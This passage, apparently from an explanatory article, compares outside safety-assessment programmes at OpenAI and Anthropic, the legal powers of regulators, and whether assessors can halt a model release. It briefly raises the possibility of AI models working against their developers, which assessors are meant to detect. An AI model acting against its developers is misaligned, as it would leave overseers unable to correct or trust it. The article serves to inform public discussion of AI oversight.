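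OpenAI's spokesperson, Gaby Raila, replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that the company expects "to deepen these relationships over time". OpenAI also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for important safety claims.

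Ahmad has a point, because an assessor who checks one claim thoroughly may learn more than one who looks at the whole company. But Ahmad is defending a different programme from the one Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If the pilot continues this way, Apollo may be unable to say whether OpenAI's models work against their developers, even if its staff do everything well.

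### Anthropic's programme

According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR employees access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. This includes company hardware, office space and internal tools. METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built.

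UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. METR can therefore follow a problem from one employee to another, whereas Apollo has to keep to a list or ask OpenAI. METR can also examine whether Anthropic keeps its safety promises, which none of OpenAI's four assessors has been asked to do.

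Anthropic gives outside evaluators three levels of access, and METR is the only organisation at the highest level. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

METR works with both companies, so readers will be tempted to compare its reports. If it describes more failures at Anthropic, the reason may just be that Anthropic let it look in more places.

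Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thought the comparison counted against the arrangement, because large banks get whole teams of examiners who build on decades of earlier inspections. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Bank inspectors also have a regulator's backing, whereas METR depends on Anthropic's consent.

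To investigate the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. Broader access would have given them even more to read.

### Whether outsiders can stop a release

None of the published terms gives an assessor the power to delay or cancel a model. Assessors can warn the company, tell the public, and in Transluce's case raise concerns directly with a committee that has that power. But they may have little time to do so before a release. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might be dangerous, a shorter period than Transluce's pilot.

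The laws give outsiders slightly more power, though mostly after a model is released. SB 53 does not require government approval before launch. A judge in Bonta's case could restrict how OpenAI develops or tests its models, but only if the state persuades the court. The state filed the lawsuit four months after the attack.

The European Commission has the most direct authority. If its evaluation of a model raises a serious and substantiated concern about a severe risk, the AI Act lets it require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This power covers only the EU market, and a recall can't retrieve published weights. The Commission would also have to get much of its evidence from the developer.

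Outside assessors depend on a company's own staff in a similar way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that outside assessments "complement and support" internal ones. They serve partly to confirm that a developer did its own assessment properly and drew sound conclusions. If nobody at the company has done that assessment, an outsider can report the gap but would need far more time and access to fill it.

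Outsiders can make a warning harder to ignore. In the earlier invented example, executives acted on half of the reports from a separate team that could only advise. If they acted on 70% because an assessor might publish the warning, the chance of stopping the release would rise from 0.27 to 0.38. Under shared work, the same pressure would raise the chance only from 0.20 to 0.28. Unless assessors find the fault themselves, they can only add pressure to a warning that someone inside the company has already given.
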